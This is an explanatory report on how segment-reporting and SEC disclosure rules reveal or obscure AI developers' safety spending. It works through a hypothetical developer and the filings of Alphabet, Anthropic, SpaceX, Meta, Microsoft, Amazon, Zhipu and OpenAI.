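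Changing the organisation chart does not always change a company's operating segments. Deloitte gives the example of a clothing retailer that puts one executive in charge of four brands that each used to have a president. The CODM still reviews each brand's results and approves its budget, so the retailer still appears to have four operating segments. SEC staff may compare the CODM's reports with board papers, budgets and executives' pay, and they don't treat a unit's absence from the CODM's reports as a safe harbour. For Safety to stop being an operating segment, Brackwater's chief executive would have to stop managing it as a separate unit.

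Even then, Brackwater would probably have to show the figure as a significant expense in the Research column if the monthly report on Research still lists Safety at $600 million, which is about 11% of the segment's costs.

Finally, Brackwater redesigns the report so that the chief executive sees Research's costs as $2.1 billion for staff and $3.5 billion for compute. Safety's costs are now spread across both lines, and the published note has no safety figure. Deleting only the safety line would not have achieved this, because the chief executive could have subtracted the $5 billion shown for all other research from the $5.6 billion total. Moving the figure to a dashboard that the chief executive receives every month would not have worked either. The redesign therefore leaves the chief executive with less information, at least in regular reports.

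The rules allow each change if it reflects how Brackwater actually operates. The company must normally recast earlier years to match, so the safety line would also disappear from the new filing's comparative figures.

### The same company under IFRS 8

IFRS 8 defines an operating segment the same way and applies the same 10% tests, so Safety has its own column at $600 million but not at $500 million. The two standards can give different results when Safety is part of Research.

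| Brackwater's arrangement | US rules | IFRS 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate segment costing $600 million | Own column | Own column |
| Separate segment costing $500 million | In "all other segments" | In "all other segments" |
| Part of Research, with a line in the CODM's report | Separate expense, if significant | Separate expense, if a material item |
| Part of Research, with no such line | No safety figure | Separate expense, if a material item |

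Under the IASB's standard, a safety line in the chief executive's report does not by itself lead to disclosure, and removing the line does not end a duty to disclose. Since the committee's 2024 decision, it has been clear that Brackwater could not avoid disclosing a material item by redesigning a report.

Brackwater could still argue that safety spending is not such an item. Companies usually classify expenses by nature, such as staff pay, or by function, such as research, and safety is a purpose that cuts across both. The $600 million is also only about 5% of its total costs of $11.6 billion. However, a company must not obscure material information by combining items that differ in nature or function. This is a matter of judgement, and most companies in Brackwater's position would probably decide that they had nothing to disclose.

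### Would a safety line mislead readers?

Developers could object that a separate safety figure is misleading because safety is built into all their research. It is hard to measure safety work separately. The engineers who remove dangerous material from training data may work for the data team, and the people who train a model to refuse harmful requests may also train it to be useful. A line for the safety team would leave out their work, and it might make a developer with a large separate team look more careful than one that spreads the work across the company.

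Another part of Christine Botosan's dissent from the 2023 rule gives the objection some support. The US rules don't require companies to reconcile each significant expense to the matching total in the group accounts, and she warned that unreconciled figures could mislead investors. A line for safety spending could include costs that the income statement splits between research and the cost of serving customers, and outsiders couldn't tell how much came from each.

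The disclosure rule covers a figure that the company already prepares and regularly gives to its chief executive, so the company does not have to calculate the cost of all its safety work. If the work is so integrated that no such figure exists, the company has nothing to disclose. If the figure exists, the company can publish it and explain that it covers one team and excludes safety work elsewhere. In 2015 Wesley Bricker, then a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, called it "troubling" that companies sought to avoid accounting standards by arguing that the result would be "misleading" or would help competitors. Ernst & Young concludes that neither concern justifies omitting a required segment disclosure.

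Investors who spoke to the FASB saw less danger than Botosan did. They said they could compare segment expenses with the group figures and question management about the differences. They also wanted to follow the same expense categories within a segment over time. An incomplete figure can be useful for that, provided the company doesn't change what it includes. If the safety team's cost fell from $600 million to $300 million, shareholders would at least have a reason to ask whether the work had stopped or moved.

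The objection is stronger as a reason for caution when comparing developers. Two companies could do the same amount of safety work and publish very different figures, or one could publish a figure and the other none. The objection also gives a developer a respectable reason to merge its safety team into research and stop reporting the cost separately to its chief executive. Some developers may sincerely believe that merging the teams produces safer models, but the segment note would look the same if the aim was to avoid publishing the figure.

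## What happens to the figures when a company reorganises?

A reorganisation often changes the segment note, even if every team keeps the same people, budget and work. IFRS and US GAAP both require many companies that reorganise to redo their earlier segment figures so that the years are comparable. IFRS calls this restating, but US GAAP now calls it recasting because, according to Deloitte's *Restatement of Segment Data Because of Changes in Reportable Segments*, the FASB wanted to avoid confusion with restatements that correct errors.

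### When a company must recast

If a US company reorganises in a way that changes the make-up of its reportable segments, it must recast its segment figures for every earlier period in the filing, including quarters. Since the 2023 update, it must do the same if it changes the information that its chief operating decision maker (CODM) regularly receives and this changes which costs count as significant segment expenses. When a segment first becomes large enough to report, the company also shows it separately in the earlier years.

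A company need not recast its earlier figures if doing so is "impracticable". The official example is a fundamental reorganisation that makes the work very difficult and expensive. The exception applies to each item separately, so a company might recast segment revenue but not one of its expense lines. It must tell readers whether it has recast. If it has not, it must publish the current year's figures on both the old and the new basis, unless that is impracticable too. Deloitte expects such cases to be unusual. Figures on both bases would at least show readers how much had moved.

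A company does not have to recast earlier figures when it changes how it measures segment profit or shares out central costs. If a developer starts charging its divisions for data centres by usage instead of headcount, it may leave earlier years unchanged, though comparable figures are preferable under the standard. It must describe the change and its effect on segment profit. Companies do not normally recast earlier figures after selling part of a segment either. Deloitte's example is a company that sells some of its computer hardware business and leaves the sold part in the earlier figures. A developer that sold a small testing business could do the same, and the segment's costs would appear to fall.

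SEC staff have said that if a company reorganises after its year-end, it should keep the old segments in that year's accounts and show the new ones only when it reports results for a period it managed under the new structure.

IFRS 8, the IASB's standard, has almost the same main duty but a narrower exception. A company can avoid restating an item only if both the information is unavailable and the cost of developing it would be excessive. The standard also does not require restatement when only the chief executive's cost report changes.

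If a company abolishes a segment, the composition of its segments has clearly changed. Both standards are harder to apply when a company moves one team out of a very large segment. The segment keeps its name, products and manager, so the company may conclude that nothing important has changed or that the amount is immaterial. Readers then see the transfer as a change in performance. Suppose a developer moves a safety team that costs $200 million a year from a product segment to head office and does not recast earlier figures. The segment's profit and the group-level costs both appear to rise by $200 million, although the company's total spending has not changed.

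### DeepMind's move in Alphabet's accounts

Alphabet reports three segments: Google Services, which includes search, advertising and YouTube; Google Cloud; and Other Bets, a group of smaller businesses such as the self-driving car company Waymo. Until the end of 2022, Other Bets included DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014. Alphabet describes Other Bets as a combination of operating segments that are not individually material, so its segment results never listed DeepMind separately.

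In its annual report for 2022, Alphabet announced that it would move DeepMind to its unallocated corporate costs from January 2023, citing the lab's growing collaboration with all three segments. It kept the old structure in the 2022 accounts, in line with the SEC staff's position. Its first accounts on the new basis covered the first quarter of 2023, with earlier periods recast (Alphabet, 2023).

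Alphabet changed its cost allocation in the same quarter. *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics* (2023) gives two examples. Google Services took on some costs of corporate initiatives that support consumer products, and Alphabet began to allocate central research and development costs using a new measure of how much each business benefits. Alphabet recast earlier periods for this change too, although recasting is only preferred, not required, under US rules.

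As a result, Alphabet has published two sets of figures for 2022. The table compares operating profit or loss, in millions of dollars, in the 2022 annual report and in the one published a year later.

| | First reported | Recast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | 86,572 | 82,699 | −3,873 |
| Google Cloud | −2,968 | −1,922 | +1,046 |
| Other Bets | −6,083 | −4,636 | +1,447 |
| Corporate costs | −2,679 | −1,299 | +1,380 |
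| Total | 74,842 | 74,842 | 0 |

Corporate costs fell by $1.4 billion even though DeepMind had been added to them, because the new allocation method moved more from head office to the Google segments than DeepMind added. If the whole $1.4 billion improvement in Other Bets came from DeepMind's departure, the allocation change must have moved about $2.8 billion. The new method may also have raised or lowered the Other Bets figure, so $1.4 billion is only a rough estimate of what DeepMind cost. That is still more information than readers had before the move or have had since, because in an ordinary year there is no second version of the figures to compare.

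Other Bets reported revenue of $1,068 million in both versions, so the lab had contributed none of it and Alphabet had removed only a cost from the segment.

### Moves that Alphabet did not recast

In April 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with the Brain team, the main AI group in Google Research, to form Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told investors that the merger would speed up progress and help develop capable systems "safely and responsibly" (Alphabet, *2023 Q1 Earnings Transcript*, 2023). The Brain team had been part of Google Services. From the second quarter, Alphabet included the team's costs in the corporate total, but it did not restate earlier periods.

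In its results for that quarter, Alphabet (2023) labelled the 2022 column "recast", but it had adjusted the column only for DeepMind and the new cost allocation, not for the Brain team. Operating profit in Google Services rose 8.5%, from $21.6 billion to $23.5 billion, but only the 2022 figure included the Brain team's costs. Investors had to guess how large those costs were. MBI Deep Dives' *Alphabet 2Q'23 Earnings Update* (2023), an investor newsletter, suggested about $500 million for the quarter without explaining how it reached that number. On that guess, the like-for-like increase would have been about 6%.

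Excluding gains and losses on currency hedging, Alphabet's corporate total rose by almost $590 million compared with the same quarter of 2022. Some of that increase came from the Brain team, but the total also covers finance, legal and philanthropic costs. Alphabet did not separate them, so the team's share of the increase cannot be worked out from the total.

The annual figures are even harder to interpret. Corporate costs rose from $1.3 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. Lower hedging gains account for about $1.7 billion of the increase, and job cuts and office closures in the first half of 2023 for up to $2.6 billion. That leaves roughly $3.5 billion for the Brain team, growth in AI research and everything else.

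Alphabet's segment note does not explain why the company treated the two moves differently. By the newsletter's guess, the Brain team's cost was equal to about 2% of Google Services' quarterly profit, which Alphabet may have considered immaterial. Alphabet may also have concluded that moving one team did not change the composition of a segment that still contained all the same products.

Alphabet did the same in April 2024, when it moved more model-building teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind. Its second-quarter report (Alphabet, 2024) again applied the change prospectively and gave no figure for the teams involved. Group-level costs, excluding hedging, doubled from $1.2 billion a year earlier to $2.4 billion. Alphabet attributed the higher profit in Google Services partly to lower compensation expenses, but did not say how much of the reduction came from staff transfers. In its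 first annual report under the new US expense rule, Alphabet put employee compensation in Google Services at $44.6 billion for 2024, down from $46.2 billion. Readers could mistake the part of that fall caused by staff transfers for cost-cutting.

The 2024 reorganisation included safety-related staff. In a memo to employees that Google published in April, Pichai wrote that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, to be closer to where the company builds its models, and that other responsibility teams would join a central trust and safety group. The segment note mentions only the teams that develop models, so an investor who relied on the accounts would not have learned that the responsible-AI staff had moved or what they cost.

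Six months later, the team behind the Gemini app also joined Google DeepMind. In its third-quarter results, Alphabet (2024) was still evaluating how this would affect its segments. It eventually left the app team's costs in Google Services, so the group-level figure now covers only some of the people who work for Google DeepMind.

Alphabet has also renamed "Corporate costs, unallocated" as "Alphabet-level activities", which includes the development of its general AI models, according to its *FAQs and General Information*. The amount rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025, according to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*. The new name better describes a total that includes frontier research. The US rule on significant expenses applies only to segments, though, so Alphabet separates employee compensation from other costs for Google Services and Google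 Cloud but not for the group-level amount.

Even a full account of Google DeepMind's budget would leave out some safety work. On an investor call about AI responsibility, an Alphabet executive said that some staff test models with Google DeepMind and monitor products after launch with the product divisions. The cost of this work could be recorded under several parts of the company.

### What DeepMind's UK accounts still show

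A UK company must file its own annual accounts with Companies House, the public register, even if its parent changes its reporting segments. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the lab's main UK company, has therefore continued to publish figures that never appeared in Alphabet's segment note. Its accounts for 2023, when Alphabet moved DeepMind out of the Other Bets segment and merged it with Google Brain, show turnover of £1.53 billion and a profit of £113 million. UK companies of this size must also publish their average number of employees and total staff costs.

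The UK company can report a profit while Other Bets reports losses because it earns its turnover by providing research to other Alphabet companies. Those payments cancel out in the group accounts, where only the cost of the research remains. The company lost £477 million in 2019 and made a profit of £44 million in 2020, when its turnover more than tripled to £826 million. The swing may reflect a change in what Alphabet paid for research, and it is little evidence of whether the research became more valuable.

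Google DeepMind's UK accounts cover a legal entity, not the whole research group. Staff who joined from the Brain team in California would normally work for another Alphabet company, so the UK figures do not cover the whole merged lab. The accounts also don't separate research by purpose, so a reader cannot find the cost of alignment research in them. They are easier to compare from year to year because Alphabet can redraw its segments without changing them, although it could still move staff or contracts to another subsidiary.

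### OpenAI's safety teams

Because OpenAI is still private, its reorganisations have left no before-and-after figures.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute that the company had "secured to date". That fixed the amount based on what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI never published the total, so nobody outside could check whether it had kept the promise.

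Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* later reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20%. These accounts come largely from people on one side of an internal dispute, though they are consistent with each other and with Leike's statement.

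OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, telling Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its wider research to help the company achieve its safety goals. The explanation may be sincere, but OpenAI gave it just after both of the team's leaders had left and one had complained about resources.

AGI Readiness, a smaller team that advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for more powerful AI, closed in October 2024. Its head, Miles Brundage, said he was leaving to do policy research more independently and that his colleagues would move to other teams. OpenAI said it supported his decision. In February 2026, the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its mission alignment team, set up in September 2024 to promote its mission among staff and the public. OpenAI described this as a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam,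 its chief futurist. Mission alignment was mainly a communications function, so its closure is weaker evidence of a cut in safety research than the end of Superalignment was.

A stock market listing might not have made these changes visible, because a promise of chips does not appear in the accounts as a cost. Even if OpenAI had published the team's cost, that line could have disappeared as Brackwater's did. The original numbers would have remained in older filings on EDGAR, but readers would have had no figures to compare them with for the years after the team closed.

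### Hiding from competitors, hiding poor results or simply reorganising

Much of the research on whether companies use their freedom over segments to hide information relies on recast figures. When US companies adopted FAS 131 in the late 1990s, they had to redo the previous year's figures, which gave researchers two versions of the same year, as Alphabet's filings do for 2022.

Philip Berger and Rebecca Hann collected these pairs by hand for *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring* (2003). They found that companies reported more segments and more detail under the new rules, which is consistent with the wider research summarised in the IFRS Foundation's explanation of IFRS 8. Analysts already had some of the new information, but not all of it. Companies that were more diversified than they had appeared had to reveal it, and investors changed their valuations.

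Berger and Hann then asked why companies had hidden certain segments. Managers might hide unusually profitable segments because publishing their margins would attract competitors, or weak ones because they fear their own shareholders. *Segment Profitability and the Proprietary and Agency Costs of Disclosure* (2007) compared the profitability of previously hidden segments with that of segments companies had already reported. The results supported fear of shareholders as a motive. Evidence for fear of competitors was mixed, although that is the reason companies usually give in public.

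One weakness of this method is that researchers see only what companies publish, under either set of rules. For *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting* (2011), Daniel Bens, Berger and Steven Monahan also used confidential US Census Bureau records on individual plants. They grouped each company's plants by industry and checked whether each group had its own segment in the published accounts or was part of a larger one. Companies were more likely to combine a group with others when reporting it separately would have helped competitors or exposed poor management, and when the rules left them more discretion. Among companies that reported only one segment, however, the researchers found no sign that managers were hiding poor results.

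In *Classification Shifting Using the "Corporate/Other" Segment* (2014), Bradley Lail, Wayne Thomas and Glyn Winterbotham report a pattern consistent with managers moving ordinary expenses from business segments to the corporate category, where Alphabet now places its AI research. Such a move leaves group profit unchanged but makes the main businesses look more profitable. The researchers inferred intent from unusual patterns across many companies, so their study cannot establish why any single company moved a cost.

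None of these studies concerns AI safety, and the motives they describe do not apply exactly to safety teams. A safety team has no profit margin that would attract competitors, although a detailed budget might reveal a developer's research priorities or launch plans. A developer might hide a cut in safety spending, or a low figure that might look embarrassing next to its public commitments, much as other companies might hide poor results. It may also move a safety team as part of an ordinary restructuring.

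The evidence in Alphabet's case supports more than one reading. The merger of DeepMind and the Brain team changed who worked together, and several divisions use the resulting models, which is a reasonable ground for keeping the cost at group level. Competitors could not have learned DeepMind's costs from the old note either, so the move hid little from them. The new cost allocation also reduced Google Services' reported profit for 2022 by $3.9 billion, which a company trying to flatter its main business would not do.

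Google Cloud reported its first profit, $191 million, in the first quarter of 2023, compared with a recast loss of $706 million a year earlier. Alphabet's new reporting method had improved Cloud's 2022 results by an average of about $260 million a quarter, so under the old method it might still have reported a loss. Investors could make this calculation because Alphabet disclosed the change and recast the earlier quarters. They could not do so for the Brain team or the teams that moved in 2024, because Alphabet published neither recast earlier figures nor the amounts involved.

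## What do AI developers' financial statements show about safety spending?

A developer whose segment note has no safety figure could still publish one in another note or in the executives' discussion of the results. US companies follow detailed rules on reporting research costs in both places, but the rules divide costs by accounting category or by what the company bought, such as labour or equipment, and never by the purpose of the research.

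### The research and development total

US companies define research and development using the FASB's ASC 730, which goes back to a 1974 standard. Research is a planned search for new knowledge that a company hopes will lead to a new or significantly better product or service. Development turns that knowledge into a plan or design. Companies are only required to disclose the total research and development cost they expensed in each period.

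Much safety work counts as research and development under ASC 730. Alignment research qualifies if the developer hopes it will improve its models. Testing before a release generally qualifies too, because the standard lists the testing of prototypes as an example. The research and development total covers salaries, equipment, a reasonable share of indirect costs and payments to contractors, so it would usually include the fee of an outside evaluator who tests a new model.

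ASC 730's definition of research and development excludes most work on a product already on sale, including routine quality control, repairs after breakdowns and continuing minor improvements. Running a classifier that screens customers' requests resembles quality control, so a developer would normally treat the computing it uses as a cost of serving customers. Building the classifier would probably still count as research and development.

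Suppose Brackwater spends its $600 million safety budget on alignment research ($300 million), testing before release ($100 million), running classifiers ($150 million) and staff who investigate misuse ($50 million). The alignment research and testing would go into research and development, the classifiers into the cost of revenue, and the investigators perhaps into administration. A reader who knew how much of the research and development spending went to safety would still miss $200 million, a third of the budget.

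### What executives must explain

Item 303 of the SEC's Regulation S-K governs "Management's Discussion and Analysis" in annual reports and registration statements. Management must explain the reasons for material changes in the line items of the financial statements, in words and numbers. Since a 2020 amendment, the rule has expressly covered material changes that offset each other within a single line item. A developer that moved money from other research to safety would therefore have to explain the shift if it was material, even if its published research total stayed the same.

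Few changes in safety spending are likely to be large enough for a developer to mention when it explains a change in its research expense. Suppose a developer's research expense rises from $5 billion to $10 billion in a year, while the safety part rises from $200 million to $300 million. Safety accounts for 2% of the increase, so executives can truthfully attribute the rise to compute and hiring. Zhipu gave much the same explanation for its own increase.

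Item 303 also requires companies to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their results. A developer that expected longer safety tests to delay its next model might have to say so, but it could do that without giving the cost of the tests.

### The split by type of cost from 2027

The FASB's update on expense disaggregation, ASU 2024-03, takes effect for annual periods beginning after 15 December 2026. Companies will have to publish a table showing how much of each expense line on their income statement consists of employee pay, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets and purchases of inventory. They must describe the remainder in words. Companies with calendar years will first do this for 2027, in reports published in early 2028. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its first table is due in mid-2028.

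Readers will then learn how much of a developer's research expense goes on pay, which will help them judge whether a lab is spending on people or machines. But chips a developer owns will appear under depreciation, while rented cloud computing will normally end up in the remainder, so two labs doing identical research could publish quite different tables.

The same cell will include the salaries of people who study deception in models and people who make those models faster. The new rule makes public a split much like the one in Brackwater's redesigned report.

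IFRS is making a similar change. IFRS 18, which applies to financial years starting from January 2027, requires companies that present expenses by function to disclose the depreciation, amortisation, employee benefits and certain write-downs included in each line. Most AI developers present research this way, but the standard does not require disclosure of the spending's purpose either.

### What SEC staff ask drug developers

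SEC staff do ask for a breakdown of research spending in one industry, drug development. When they review a drug developer's filings, they often send a comment letter asking how much the company spent on each major project in each period. If the company does not track costs by project, staff ask it to say so, explain why, and give another breakdown, such as by type of cost or stage of development. They rely mainly on Item 303 for these requests, since ASC 730 requires companies to disclose only total research and development costs.

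Many drug companies now include a table of this kind without waiting for a letter. They typically list outside costs, such as payments to clinical trial contractors, by drug candidate, but give salaries and laboratory costs as a single amount because the same scientists work on several drugs.

An AI developer could follow the same pattern by listing, for each model, its fees to outside evaluators and the compute used in pre-release tests, and reporting its alignment researchers' pay as a single total. Pre-release testing is most like a clinical trial because a bad result can delay a launch. Alignment research is less like one because its results may benefit every later model.

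SEC staff also have less reason to ask AI developers about safety spending than to ask drug companies about trial costs. A small drug company may depend on one or two candidates, and the cost of its trials helps investors estimate when its money will run out. An AI developer's safety spending rarely helps with that estimate. Staff comments are not rules, and a developer could reply that it does not track safety costs separately. Even that reply would inform the public, because the SEC publishes its letters and the companies' replies.

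The industry codes on SEC filings make it less likely that staff will extend the practice from drug developers to AI developers out of habit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the code for prepackaged software on its cover. The SEC's technology office reviews companies with that code, while a separate life sciences office reviews drug developers.

The SEC releases its correspondence no earlier than 20 business days after it completes a review, so its letters to Anthropic could appear from mid-December 2026. Until then, outsiders can only compare drafts. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) found that the company had reorganised its table of contractual obligations between its first confidential draft in June and its public filing in October. The table at first separated leases of real estate from leases of infrastructure equipment, but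 later used the standard accounting categories of operating and finance leases, which do not show what the company was leasing. The analysis could not establish whether SEC staff had asked for the change, but it shows that a breakdown can change considerably during a review.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts would be the most likely of any listed developer's to show what safety costs. The company sells little besides its AI models, so its accounts do not mix AI costs with those of other businesses, such as rockets or advertising. It also presents itself as a company founded around safety. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in the version it made public on 26 October, links its corporate structure to its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility".

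Anthropic's three main cost lines are cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing, as is usual for a software company. Compute is the largest expense and is spread across all three. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure out of total operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which drew on a draft prospectus.

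Anthropic disclosed its total spending on compute and infrastructure for the first half of 2026 and the part spent on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimated how the rest was divided. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars, with small differences due to rounding.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers (reported) | 1.02 | 2.38 |
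| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Total (reported) | 2.33 | 8.95 |

Safety spending could fall under every expense category. Alignment experiments and pre-release tests belong with training and research. Screening requests with a classifier adds to the cost of serving customers when the user pays, and to the cost of free access when the user doesn't. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides compute between training, research and serving customers.

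The split also leaves out staff costs, which may be a large part of the cost of safety research. Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion and operating loss of $693 million imply operating costs of about $17.0 billion for the half-year. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers, partner fees and marketing took 34% of revenue, or roughly $5.5 billion. That leaves about $11.4 billion for research, administration and everything else. At least $5.9 billion of this was compute, so up to $5.5 billion went on pay, offices and other costs. Readers cannot tell how much of either amount was for safety.

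It would be hard to judge whether Anthropic's safety spending is material. For example, if a hypothetical 5% of the compute for training, research and internal use had gone to safety, it would have cost about $300 million over the six months. An accountant might well call that immaterial, since it is less than 2% of operating costs. But it is also more than 40% of the operating loss, which might matter to an investor who wanted to know when the company would make a profit.

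Anthropic's third-quarter results give examples of expenses large enough to be reported separately. The company had revenue of $16,956 million and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term commitments, which cost much more than long-term capacity, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Investors know the quarterly cost of the donation programme because it helped turn a profit into a loss. Safety spending would need a similarly large effect on the results before Item 303 clearly required a figure for it.

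The jump in compute costs would also make a safety spending figure harder to interpret if Anthropic published one. *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. If Anthropic spreads the cost of the expensive short-term chips across its shared pool, the same safety test costs more in that quarter than it did before. Safety spending in dollars could therefore rise without any additional testing. Reporting chip-hours would avoid this problem.

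Anthropic also reports revenue per dollar of compute to investors, a measure that makes safety research look unproductive. The ratio rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and the third-quarter figures imply about $1.70. Compute used for alignment research lowers the ratio immediately and may never raise revenue in a way anyone can trace. The same is true of long-term research into better models, so a manager trying to improve the ratio would have a reason to cut both.

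Anthropic was constrained more by chips than by cash. It held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to a close reading of its filing in the newsletter thezvi. The accounts include only what the company paid for the chips used in a safety experiment, not the revenue it gave up by not using them for customers.

The cost of delays is also omitted. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company had postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a decision could easily cost more than a year of alignment salaries, but it does not appear as an identifiable expense. One commentator, writing at thezvi, thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and suggested that the company wanted to sound as normal as possible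 to investors. This is an interpretation of the filing's tone, but it is hard to disprove without figures.

Staff numbers might be a better guide than costs. The filing reported about 5,300 employees at the end of September. SEC rules require companies to describe their workforce, including the number of employees, where this is material to understanding the business, but do not require a breakdown by type of work.

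Anthropic's segment note could add a figure for safety spending if the company reports a single segment, as its shared pool of compute suggests, and if its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is its chief operating decision maker (CODM). If Amodei then received a quarterly report that divided research costs into training, product work and safety, Anthropic would probably have to disclose any significant safety cost.

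### SpaceX

In its prospectus, SpaceX reported a separate operating result for its AI business, formerly xAI, so readers can follow AI apart from rockets and satellites. Alphabet's investors cannot do this for Google DeepMind. The total research and development expense that ASC 730 requires companies to disclose is less helpful at SpaceX, because it also includes rocket and satellite engineering.

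An operating loss is a weak guide to what a company spends on developing AI, and SpaceX's became a weaker one within weeks. In a passage of its S-1 reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), the company disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to rent capacity in SpaceX's Colossus data centres. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Tom's Hardware reported that by October the arrangement had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

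At the original price, Anthropic's rent comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, more than the $2.47 billion that SpaceX's AI business lost in the first three months of the year. If SpaceX counts the rent as revenue of that business, the loss could shrink or disappear without any change in what SpaceX spends on its own model, Grok, or on testing Grok for dangerous abilities. The business's costs would also combine depreciation on the chips Anthropic rents with depreciation on the chips that train Grok. An investor comparing costs from year to year would need to separate the cost of renting out chips from the cost of developing Grok before examining safety spending.

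### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The other large US developers, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, report AI inside much bigger businesses, and none of them gives an amount for AI safety work. Meta has two segments, Family of Apps and Reality Labs, and most of its AI costs fall in the first, which includes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its research and development expense was about $57.4 billion in 2025. Microsoft spent $32.5 billion on research in the year to June 2025. It divides its business into productivity software, cloud services and personal computing, all of which sell AI products, and has recorded its share of OpenAI's losses outside all three segments, in other income and expense. Amazon sells AI models through its cloud segment, Amazon Web Services. Its income statement combines research with the cost of running data centres and maintaining existing services, under "technology and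 infrastructure".

Meta has shown that a company can total its safety spending even when the work is spread across engineering, operations and contractors, much as AI safety work is. In September 2021, when it was still called Facebook and faced criticism over harm to its users, it announced that it had spent more than $13 billion on "safety and security" since 2016 and had 40,000 people working in the area. The spending figure mostly concerned moderating posts and protecting accounts, which is different from an AI developer's safety work. Facebook chose when to publish the figure and what to count, and no accounting standard defined "safety" or "security".

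### OpenAI and Zhipu

OpenAI has no public filing, but some of its accounts for 2025 have leaked. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the writer Ed Zitron reported the audited figures and the *Financial Times* verified them. OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13.07 billion, so it lost $20.92 billion on its operations. Its net loss was much larger, at $60.4 billion. But Asianet Newsable had earlier reported a net loss of $39 billion, also citing audited figures seen by the *Financial Times*. The two figures may differ because they count different owners' shares of the loss, or one of them may be wrong. The net loss is therefore uncertain, and the share of the $34 billion spent on safety cannot be determined from these reports.

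Zhipu's accounts are public and audited, but they show little more about safety spending. They give a single total for research, which under IFRS excludes any development costs the company has recorded as an asset. Those costs could include late tests of a model.

The table sets out where each company's accounts leave a reader who is looking for safety spending.

| Company | Where the AI work sits | Research expense | Safety figure |
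|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The whole company | Separate line | None in the main cost lines or the compute split |
| SpaceX | AI business with its own operating result | Group total, including rockets and satellites | None in the AI operating result |
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind in group-level costs, the Gemini app in Google Services | Group total | None |
| Meta | Mostly Family of Apps | Group total | None |
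| Microsoft | All three segments, with OpenAI's losses outside them | Group total | None |
| Amazon | Mainly Amazon Web Services | Part of "technology and infrastructure" | None |
| Zhipu | The whole company | Single total | None in the research total |
| OpenAI | No public filing | Not filed | Not filed |

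## What do risk factors say about safety work?

A developer that publishes no safety figure in its accounts may still describe its safety work in words. The SEC's Regulation S-K sets out what companies must write about their business, risks and cybersecurity. Of these rules, only the one on cybersecurity requires a company to explain how it manages a risk.

### What the narrative must cover

Item 101 governs the description of the business. Besides its headcount, a company must disclose any workforce measures or targets that it focuses on in running the business, if they are material to understanding it. If a developer's managers aimed to have a fixed share of researchers working on alignment, the developer might have to disclose that target. Item 101 also covers the material effects of complying with government regulation, including the effects on earnings and competitive position. The cost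 of complying with an AI safety law could fall under this requirement, but voluntary safety research would not.

Item 105 governs risk factors, the things that make an investment speculative or risky. *17 CFR 229.105(b)*, as posted on myctrl.tools, requires a concise explanation of how each risk affects the company or its securities. If the risk factors run to more than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front. Until 2020, companies had to discuss their "most significant" risks. The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) changed the test to "material". The National Law Review reported at the time that the SEC thought this would reduce generic warnings and perhaps shorten the section.

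Risk sections usually leave out what a company is doing about its risks, and SEC staff often discourage companies from including it. During a review, staff may ask a company to delete "mitigating language", such as a clause beginning "although we test our models extensively", because it can make the danger sound smaller than it is. This keeps investors from being falsely reassured, but it also means that a developer with excellent tests and one with hardly any could publish the same warning. Either could describe its tests in the business section, where companies have much more choice about what to include.

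Cybersecurity is the exception because of Item 106, which the SEC adopted in 2023. According to *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*, annual reports must describe the company's processes for assessing, identifying and managing material cybersecurity risks, and how the board oversees those risks. They must also describe management's role, including which managers or committees are responsible and what relevant expertise they have. The rule does not require companies to disclose a budget or headcount.

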